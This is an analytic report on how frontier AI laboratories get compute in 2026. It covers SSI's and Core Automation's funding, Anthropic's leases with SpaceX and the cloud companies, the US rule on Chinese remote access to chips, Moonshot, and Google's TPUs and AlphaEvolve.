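SSI gets its computing hardware from companies that also own shares in it. In April 2025 it was doing most of its research on Google's TPUs, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested the same month. The 2026 deal with Nvidia gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI hardware. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within twelve months.

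Only about 50 people work at SSI. Having no customers didn't protect it from the competition for talent. In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the company and failed, then hired its chief executive, Gross (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Sutskever replaced him, and Levy became president.

SSI has also softened its strategy a little. In November 2025 Sutskever said that even a laboratory heading straight for superintelligence would probably release it gradually. He also argued that month that the returns from making models bigger were falling, and that the industry was in some sense back in an age of research (陈 (2026), *50亿美元砸向AI初创企业*, from the Chinese financial news service Yicai). Eight months later, SSI announced that its research was "worth scaling".

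That fits the earlier evidence that ideas eventually need testing at scale. But a company that has just received $5 billion for chips would be unlikely to announce that its research wasn't ready for them.

### How far $8 billion goes

Suppose an H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour to rent, the price assumed earlier for research agents' experiments. A full year then costs $17,520. The table shows how much compute each sum would rent for one year if the laboratory spent it on nothing else:

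| Money | Amount | H100-equivalents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Core Automation's confirmed funding | $0.1 billion | 5,700 |
| Nvidia's investment in SSI | $5 billion | 285,000 |
| All of SSI's known funding | $8 billion | 457,000 |
| Anthropic's research compute, at the third-quarter rate | $29 billion a year | 1.65 million |

The last row assumes that research still took 73% of Anthropic's compute bill, as it did in the first half of 2026. At $3 an hour, every figure in the right-hand column would be a third lower, but their ratios would be the same. Everything SSI is known to have raised in two years would pay for a little over three months of Anthropic's research compute. Nvidia's $5 billion equals what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, although the same money buys more computation now.

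This money also can't sustain SSI's planned growth for long. If its compute rises steadily to ten times the present level over a year, and Nvidia's $5 billion pays for exactly that year, SSI will be spending about $9 billion a year by the end. Another $5 billion would then last less than seven months.

FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have about 0.25 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so these figures somewhat understate SSI's relative capacity, but SSI would still be years behind OpenAI.

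Better research could make up for some of this. In the earlier worked example, where agents do all the research and labour has an exponent of 0.55, a laboratory spending $5 billion a year could match one spending $29 billion if its model did about 24 times as much useful research per unit of compute. SSI would probably have to catch up before it could build a lead that large.

So if SSI never leads, its shortage of compute will be enough to explain why, whether or not customers matter. The decoupling argument is also about a laboratory whose own model already does much of the research, and SSI had to start without such a model. A laboratory in that position must either build its own research agents or rent them from competitors, who may restrict them as Anthropic restricts Fable.

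Success would be much more informative. If SSI built a leading model with a fraction of its rivals' money and no users, it would be hard to argue that a laboratory needs customers for their data. It would be weaker evidence about whether a laboratory needs revenue, because SSI's investors would have paid for the work.

SSI said from the start that it wouldn't release anything along the way, so its silence doesn't mean it has failed. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said it would launch a model in August 2026, and more rumours followed in October, but nothing appeared. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have released nothing by the end of 2028. It expects the company to reach a frontier-class model around June 2030 without having shown the public anything. These are guesses about a very secretive company. In August, FutureSearch had put the chance of a release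 or announcement in 2026 at 38%, and it cut that to 3% when Baker's launch didn't happen.

Thinking Machines Lab would be a better comparison, because it has similar origins and a commercial product. Its founder was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and it sells tools for customising AI models. Nvidia has invested in it too, and says the two companies will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. One gigawatt is four times what FutureSearch expects SSI to have in 2028. Having a product may have helped Thinking Machines secure more computing capacity, but the deployment is still only planned, and the company will need some of that capacity to serve its customers.

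### Core Automation's plan to automate itself

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, saying the fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer possible there. His new company, Core Automation, aims to be "the most automated AI lab in the world" and is starting by automating its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Joanne Jang, formerly a general manager at OpenAI, is reportedly a co-founder (Tech Jacks Solutions' *Ex-OpenAI VP Launches Core Automation*).

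Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026), a profile for investors, explains how the automation is supposed to work. Researchers pick a repetitive task, such as reviewing papers, setting up an experiment or debugging code, and give it to an agent. They check what the agent got right and wrong, then use what they learn to build the next version. People still come up with new hypotheses and make the main design decisions.

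OpenAI and Anthropic already work in much the same way, with far more chips and better models than a new company is likely to have, so automation alone won't give Core Automation an advantage. It is relying on new learning algorithms, with which it hopes to build models that need 100 times less data than today's and continue to learn from experience.

If a model of the same size needed only a hundredth of the data, and trained on each piece once, its first long training run would take about a hundredth of the compute. For that run, a small laboratory with 5,700 chips could match one using current methods on 570,000. But Core Automation would still have to find the algorithm with the chips it has now, and a larger rival that learned the algorithm could use it too.

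Core Automation first tried to raise between $500 million and $1 billion, The Decoder reports. Sacra confirms only $100 million, raised at a valuation of $1 billion, with Nvidia among the reported investors. The $100 million would cover Anthropic's research compute for little more than a day. In May 2026 Core Automation was discussing raising another $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, while it had no product or revenue and was still trying to automate its own research.

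Core Automation's research could make customers more important. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, so a laboratory has to collect users' data and train again. A model that learned from every job it did would improve faster the more work people gave it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports speculation that SSI is working on something similar, a model that updates itself as it reads. If either company succeeds without customers, its invention may work best for whichever company has the most customers.

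### What investors are paying for

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its November listing price. SSI's last known valuation, $32 billion, is about 2% of that. An investor who bought at that valuation and gave SSI a 2% chance of becoming as valuable as Anthropic, and otherwise expected it to be worth nothing, would expect to roughly break even. If SSI had to sell half of itself to new investors along the way, the chance would have to be about 4%. This calculation ignores the years of waiting, but it shows why people will fund a laboratory with no sales and a high chance of failure.

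They also show that the investors haven't given up on customers. SSI could be worth $1.5 trillion only if people expected it to make a lot of money eventually, whether by selling a superintelligence or by using it in its own business. Investors might get some money back sooner by selling the company to a larger laboratory, and Meta's interest in buying SSI suggests there would be buyers.

For now, they are mostly paying for people. 陈 writes that investors have trusted SSI largely because they trust Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, and later on OpenAI's GPT models. That fits the earlier claim that a few people's judgement becomes more valuable as more compute depends on it.

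SSI takes that claim unusually far. Nvidia's investment amounts to $100 million for each of SSI's roughly 50 employees. If SSI spent the whole investment on compute in a year, and about a third of its budget went on salaries, as at other laboratories, it would also pay its staff $2.5 billion, or $50 million each. It can't have been paying that much in cash, because its first $3 billion would have run out in little more than a year. Levy describes the approach as "a small, cracked team" with a big computer. This approach makes sense if a few very good researchers can direct that much compute themselves, or if agents will soon do most of the work for them.

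Nvidia has its own reasons to invest. Globes expects SSI to repay it by buying its processors. Suppose the chips cost Nvidia 30 cents for every dollar of sales, and SSI spends the whole $5 billion on them. Nvidia earns back $3.5 billion in profit, so its shares in SSI effectively cost $1.5 billion. But this discount exists only if Nvidia would not otherwise have sold the chips. When chips are scarce, it could have made the same profit from another customer and kept its $5 billion.

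Nvidia (2026) says it made the deal after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's future hardware. Without sales to show investors, SSI had to reveal its secrets to a firm that supplies and invests in its competitors. Nvidia's approval is mildly encouraging, but FutureSearch points out that praise from a commercial partner is no substitute for an independent assessment.

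Investors can also be as impatient as customers. Globes reports that some of SSI's backers are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. The same article repeated Baker's prediction of an imminent launch, so its account of this pressure may be no more reliable than that prediction. Still, 陈 notes that investments this large usually depend on a startup reaching agreed milestones. If Nvidia's investment does, SSI has deadlines even without a product.

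So far, laboratories without a product have raised fairly small amounts by the standards of the leading laboratories. Flapping Airplanes, another research company trying to make models learn from less data, raised $180 million. In the month it invested in SSI, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for OpenAI's data-centre capacity. Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI defaulted, and it could consider such a large guarantee because OpenAI has revenue to pay the rent. Anthropic, too, already had billions in sales when it borrowed against future sales. To match the roughly $250 billion that Anthropic had after its listing, SSI would have to raise about thirty times as much as it has so far.

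## Renting compute: SpaceX, the cloud companies and the US rule on Chinese access

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, often from companies that run competing laboratories. If compute remains the scarce input once agents do the research, the chips' owners should be able to raise prices, demand shares in the laboratories or keep the chips for themselves. In 2026 prices rose and some owners took shares. There is much less evidence that owners held chips back from a competitor. The clearest threat to a laboratory's supply came from a government.

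### Five laboratories at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five laboratories used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
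| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Cloud companies own nearly all of the capacity in the OpenAI and Anthropic rows, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The figures for Google and Meta cover only the compute they give their frontier laboratories, and Epoch AI has to guess how large that share is.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own figures for electrical power. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or rented cheaper chips.

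Owning compute hadn't put anyone in the lead. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used, and SpaceX's laboratory worked mostly in its own data centres. Neither was ahead of the two laboratories that rented. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about compute owners, but agents were doing very little of the research in 2025, so it doesn't show what happens when they do most of it.

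Renters also had many other sources of compute, since the five laboratories together used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have two fifths in two and a half years and about four fifths within five. By then, their compute could grow only about as fast as the owners build more.

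By May 2026, renting an AI chip for an hour already cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, even though new chips usually do more work for the money. The chips' owners were therefore probably earning more on each unit of compute, as expected in a shortage.

### SpaceX and its largest tenant

SpaceX built two large data centres around Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, for its own laboratory. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, later said the company didn't need all the capacity, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent some of it to Anthropic. At the time, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

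Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare the terms that SpaceX published in June with those in Anthropic's October filing:

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Length | Through May 2029 | Into 2029 |
| Most that Anthropic could pay | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
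| Notice required from either side | 90 days | 90 days |

The maximum had been $84.5 billion in a draft that Reuters saw in September (IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026)), so Anthropic's appetite was growing quickly.

The June price looks high. It covered about 325,000 chips, or $5.27 per chip per hour, though many of them are more powerful than an H100. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1's roughly 220,000 chips as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the rest of the 325,000 are Nvidia's newer GB200s, each worth about two and a half H100s, Anthropic was paying roughly $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, 50% more than the $2 assumed earlier for SSI. Epoch AI also suspected a large premium. At the same hourly price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic's total estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

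The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either company can end the agreements much sooner. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the first agreement could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. If both ended then, Anthropic would pay less than $19 billion from December onwards.

SpaceX presented the short notice as a sign of its strength. Musk wrote in May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." A few days later SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts since its business didn't depend on them.

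By the autumn that was harder to believe. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits the AI business with SpaceX's first profit as a public company. SpaceX could probably find other tenants, but it would need ones willing to pay as much.

Anthropic could lose even more. At the full rate, its SpaceX leases cost $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as its entire compute bill from July to September. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) puts payments due under longer contracts at $5.2 billion for the last quarter of the year. SpaceX could therefore soon account for more than half of Anthropic's compute spending, but a smaller share of its chips, because short-term compute costs more.

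If SpaceX gave notice in January, much of the capacity meant to replace it might not exist yet. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either can be cancelled or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or a building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors assume instead that Anthropic will drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX's compute is so expensive. Both are possible, and whichever company has the better alternative in January will be able to ask for a new price.

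Losing SpaceX's compute wouldn't necessarily stop Anthropic's research. When the first lease began, Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said the capacity was for serving customers (*Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026)). The loss would affect customers first, unless Anthropic moved chips from research to serve them.

SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. If even Google needs to rent from a smaller competitor, the shortage extends across the industry. SpaceX's own laboratory was probably the smallest of the five, yet it chose to rent compute to two laboratories that were ahead of it.

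### Whether the cloud companies are holding back

In October several outlets reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. Сизов (2026), in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*, and 張 (2026), in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？*, both take this from the Wall Street Journal's report on a draft of Anthropic's registration statement. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) makes the same claim in nearly the same words, so these reports should count as one piece of evidence.

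The sentence that 張 quotes from the draft makes a more cautious claim, that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and make it harder for Anthropic to get compute. Companies list things that might go wrong in this part of a prospectus, so the sentence doesn't establish that any supplier has withheld compute.

The contracts point the other way. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic must spend "regardless of actual usage":

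| Supplier | Minimum spending | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Google and Amazon were also lending Anthropic money or buying its shares. In March Google bought about $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions. In April Amazon bought $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps tied to compute capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a total that would be hard to reach if the main suppliers were refusing to sell.

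But they could have become less willing after the spring, and a company can sell Anthropic a lot of compute while refusing to sell it everything it asks for. Anthropic seems to have been shorter of compute than its rivals. In a November survey cited by the technology analyst Patience, usage limits had recently slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Google's Gemini.

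The evidence is good that Anthropic couldn't get enough compute, but a general shortage would explain this just as well as competition with the cloud companies. A sold-out cloud company disappoints all its customers, including those it doesn't compete with, and Anthropic's demand was growing unusually fast. To show that competition was the motive, we would need evidence that the cloud companies gave similar customers more capacity, newer chips or better prices. The October reports contain no such evidence.

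Anthropic also made deals with smaller suppliers. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, describes a $10 billion agreement with Volta, a seven-month-old company, and compares Anthropic's buying to a hedging strategy. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) counts eighteen ties between Anthropic and the companies that supply it, invest in it or house its chips, including an $11.6 billion commitment to Akamai.

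Some of these suppliers need Anthropic more than it needs them. Patience reports that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing a site, and that up to $44.6 billion of business with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale hasn't found. A young company that borrows to buy chips can't easily threaten the customer whose rent will repay the loan. Owning compute gives Google or Amazon much more leverage, because they could leave some chips idle without going bankrupt.

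The large cloud companies also control a route to customers. According to 張, 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon's and Google's platforms, and when Amazon sells access to Claude, it takes half of the remaining gross profit. Epoch AI's documentation implies a smaller share, 20–25% of the revenue from running Claude. Either way, Anthropic depends on these companies for sales as well as chips. A laboratory that no longer needed customers would not need the cloud companies for sales, but it would probably depend on them more for chips.

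### The price of an hour on a chip

The rent depends on what the owner and the laboratory could each do without the other. Suppose an hour on one chip is worth $10 to a laboratory, $2 to the owner's own researchers and $4 to another tenant, and the laboratory could rent a similar chip elsewhere for $5. The rent must then fall between the $4 the owner could get from the other tenant and the $5 the laboratory would pay elsewhere. If no other supplier has chips left, the upper limit rises to $10.

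Having several suppliers keeps that upper limit low and means that losing one doesn't stop the laboratory altogether. But it gives little protection when none of them has spare capacity, which was Anthropic's situation for much of 2026. Patience adds that the large cloud companies own most of the capacity Anthropic uses, so they have a lot of say over its costs even if it has many suppliers.

Long contracts protect against a different danger, that a supplier will raise its price or leave once the laboratory relies on it. In return, Anthropic can end its three cloud agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. How well the contracts protect Anthropic depends on what each supplier has promised to deliver. The Amazon deal, for example, includes up to five gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. In an amended version of its filing, Anthropic warns that suppliers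 that depend on outside finance may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all.

An owner with a weaker model can often earn more by renting out its compute. In the example, the owner gets $2 from an hour of its own research and at least $4 from a tenant. Renting could still be a mistake if the compute helps to build a competitor that later defeats the owner. SpaceX's rent at the October price is about $37 billion a year, or about 2.5% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at its listing. SpaceX therefore does better to rent out the chips unless keeping them for a year would raise its chance of building an equally valuable laboratory by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

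SpaceX's chance might well be lower than that, because its models have been far behind. It can also use the rent it collects to build more data centres. Musk wanted more than a million chips running by the end of 2026, and SpaceX forecasts annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars from AI infrastructure once it has ten gigawatts of capacity.

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so a rise in its value can make up for some of the business they lose to Claude. If Google owned 14.99% of Anthropic, the most their agreement allows, a $100 billion rise in Anthropic's value would add about $15 billion to the value of Google's stake. Amazon's limit is 12%, and either company can waive its own limit. The shares give Google and Amazon little formal control, because Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock, according to Anthropic's filing.

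### What changes when agents do the research

Automated research makes an hour on a chip more valuable to a laboratory, but the rent needn't rise if there is spare capacity. In the example above, a laboratory that now gets $20 of value from the hour will still pay no more than $5 if it can rent elsewhere at that price. In a shortage, it will pay up to $20, and competing laboratories with good agents will also offer more. Most of the gain from automation could then go to the owners of the chips.

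An interruption in compute would also do more damage if agents did all the research. Under Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic's software progress, losing half of the company's compute slows progress by about 27%. With agents doing all the research, the same loss would slow progress by half, because agents can't run without chips, while human researchers can still read, argue and plan.

During a 90-day notice period, a laboratory working at 1.9 times the old pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, would make almost six months of progress at the old pace. It could use that time to finish important work, but it would lose more progress the longer it took to find a replacement.

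Long contracts would become more valuable to the tenant and more tempting for the owner to break. If an owner had agreed to charge $3 for compute that its own laboratory could now turn into research worth $20, it might prefer to break the contract and pay compensation. A court could award the tenant money years later, when the race might already be over. The owner might also avoid breaking the contract openly by delivering new capacity slowly.

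In some ways, better agents would help a laboratory that rents its compute. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and software written to run well on one usually needs work before it runs well on another. Agents that are good at low-level code should reduce that work, so a laboratory could switch suppliers faster. It could also offer research in place of some of the rent. An owner with a mediocre model might want its tenant's best agents more than cash, especially if the tenant refuses to sell them to anyone else. Neither SpaceX nor the cloud companies are known to have made such a trade with Anthropic.

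Whether an owner would keep its chips depends heavily on how close its own laboratory is to the lead. If r is above 1 and the leader is pulling away, an owner that is far behind has little hope of catching up, so it might as well collect rent from the leader. An owner whose model is almost as good could take the lead by keeping the chips. That makes a company like Google a more dangerous supplier for Anthropic than SpaceX, even though Google's contract is longer and harder to leave.

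### When a government withdraws access

The US government can stop Chinese laboratories from renting American chips, even if the chips' owners are willing. Some laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. A US rule to prevent this took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it wants to ensure that companies can't get round its existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements".

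Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US rule on Chinese access. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to businesses with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

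Data centres that work together as one system are counted together towards the limit, so a Chinese laboratory might be able to stay below it by renting in several unconnected places. Computing power split this way would be useless for a large training run, but it would suit the kind of small experiment behind many of the innovations in Barnett's study. The rule should therefore hinder large runs, and the testing of ideas at scale, much more than early research.

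Nvidia had already curbed overseas rentals to Chinese users by setting its partners a 51% non-Chinese quota, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The rule quickly affected data-centre owners. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Other operators are looking for American tenants, which the rule makes easier because its new licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries exempt many American users.

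Owning chips gave these operators very little power. They still need Nvidia for the next generation of chips, and data centres that keep serving large Chinese customers without a licence may "face future export restrictions". So some of the power that the decoupling argument assigns to compute owners belongs to Nvidia and the US government.

American laboratories may benefit from the capacity that Chinese ones lose. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19. The rule may have contributed by making Asian operators look for new customers, but AI companies' shares were also falling and finance was tightening that month, so the causes are hard to separate.

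### How much Moonshot would lose

Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, is the best-known case of a laboratory that might be slowed down. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026) adds that Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, but the article relays the same Reuters reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

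The figure is at least plausible. If each release brings the same amount of progress, doubling the interval between releases means working at half the pace. Under Tadepalli's exponent, Moonshot would have to lose nearly four fifths of its compute to slow down that much. If its agents did all the research, losing half would be enough. A laboratory that trains mainly on overseas chips could lose that much compute. The interval might also double simply because a final training run takes about twice as long on half the chips.

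But the forecast is about a complete loss of access, which hadn't happened by early December. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until about 17 February 2027. The government is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it.

Moonshot may also have other chips. The US government says Moonshot bought Nvidia Blackwell systems as well as renting time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They also note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. If these routes stay open, Moonshot won't lose all its computing power.

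Chinese laboratories are losing training data as well as chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at stopping competitors from training on their models' answers. The Business Times partly attributes the delay of another Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to these safeguards. The model was due in November, when the US rule had barely begun. In the meantime Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company says a new design lets it match models about three times as large. If this claim about its own product is true, better ideas can make up for some missing compute.

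This is reasonable evidence that Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips, but weak evidence that losing them would double the time between its releases. The timing of the next release may help to separate the possible causes of a delay. Kimi K3 was out by late July 2026, so on the usual schedule K4 would appear around January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres. Faisal reports that it may not arrive until mid-2027. If K4 is already late when those data centres start to need a licence, the new rule can't be the only cause, and Nvidia's earlier limits or the safeguards on American models would explain more of the delay.

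## Google: a laboratory whose parent owns the compute

Unlike Moonshot and Anthropic, Google DeepMind doesn't depend on outside companies for compute. Its parent, Alphabet, probably owns more AI compute than any other firm. If compute and model quality are the inputs that matter, Google should gain more from automated research than anyone else. But for much of 2026, its models were behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips.

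### From the chip to the model

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, installs them in its own data centres and uses them to train DeepMind's Gemini models. It announced the first TPU in 2016 and is now on the seventh generation, according to PPC Land. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs made up about three quarters of Google's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Nvidia chips made up nearly all the rest.

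Google's chips cost it less because it designs them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimates that Google's latest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip. Google also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI therefore puts Google's cost below $1 an hour for each H100-equivalent, less than half the $2 assumed earlier for a laboratory that rents compute.

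Google still relies on suppliers. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has named memory chips as one of the tightest constraints, because the companies that make them can't expand quickly. Google was also so short of compute that it rented some from SpaceX.

Money is less of a constraint. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), about what Anthropic's compute would cost for a whole year at its third-quarter rate. DeepMind therefore comes closer than any other large laboratory to the strong version of decoupling. If it stopped selling Gemini, Google's advertisers would still pay for the research. Not all of the profit is spare, though, because Google planned this spring to invest about $180 billion, more than four quarters of profit at that rate.

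### Who gets the chips

DeepMind has to share the compute with the rest of Google. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. Cloud rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, but it also runs Gemini for businesses. The other half of the compute supports DeepMind's research, the Gemini app, Search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates how much of each half DeepMind's work took at the end of 2025:

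| Part of Google | Working capacity (H100-equivalents) | DeepMind's share | DeepMind's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 1.7 million | 35% | 0.6 million |
| Everything else | 1.7 million | 57% | 1.0 million |
| Total | 3.4 million | 46% | 1.6 million |

Google had about twice as much working compute as OpenAI, but its researchers had only slightly more to use. Judging by Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had roughly a million H100-equivalents for research, against about 900,000 at OpenAI. Epoch AI admits to a lot of guesswork about DeepMind's share of Google's compute, which could be anywhere from a third to two thirds and includes some that serves customers.

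Pichai says Google gives DeepMind priority for compute. In July, asked how Google divides its TPUs, he said the first priority was "what we need to compete at the frontier" (Haranas, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*, 2026). In October, he described the policy as "forgoing short-term revenues" at Google Cloud (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). He didn't say how much revenue Google gave up or how many chips DeepMind received.

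Cloud still seems to get enough compute to grow quickly. Its revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Its backlog of undelivered orders grew from $240 billion, the figure in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, to $514 billion by July. Google can put DeepMind first and still fill those orders if it adds compute fast enough. But Pichai said the compute available today reflects decisions he made in 2024. If research agents suddenly became much more useful, Google could quickly give them many more chips only by taking those chips from another use.

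*Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google has started selling TPUs for use outside its own data centres. Pichai presents this as a way to meet outside demand while keeping more of Google's own capacity for Gemini. Selling chips also weakens Google's control, because it can't take back a chip it has sold.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

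Google has been using AI to improve its own infrastructure since before OpenAI had its research intern. In May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini to rewrite computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process:

1. An engineer explains the task and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores solutions.
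2. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its collection and asks the language model to change them.
3. It runs the new versions, and the evaluator checks that they are correct and scores them, for example on speed.
4. It adds the best correct versions to the collection, where they become starting points for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety in the collection, for instance by favouring programs of different lengths, because a program that is slightly worse now may lead to a much better one later.

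Like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, AlphaEvolve needs answers that a computer can check. Unlike R1-Zero's training, which changed the model, AlphaEvolve changes only the programs. Gemini benefits if one of those programs helps to train or run it.

Google Cloud has reported AlphaEvolve's main early results. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. It also made an important kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and proposed a circuit change that Google built into its next TPUs.

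The two training figures show how little one improvement can do. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. If algorithms get three times better every year, as in the earlier illustration, a 1% saving is about three days' progress.

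A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of quickly available data. This job had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes, and suggested ways to reduce software's storage needs by nearly 9%. Google chose which successes to publish and gave no figure for how much faster DeepMind's research was going overall.

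Yudkowsky's doubt about UberTool, which could improve its own tools but not its suppliers' chips, applies only partly to Google, because Gemini can help design the chips that train the next Gemini. But that loop is slow because Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead.

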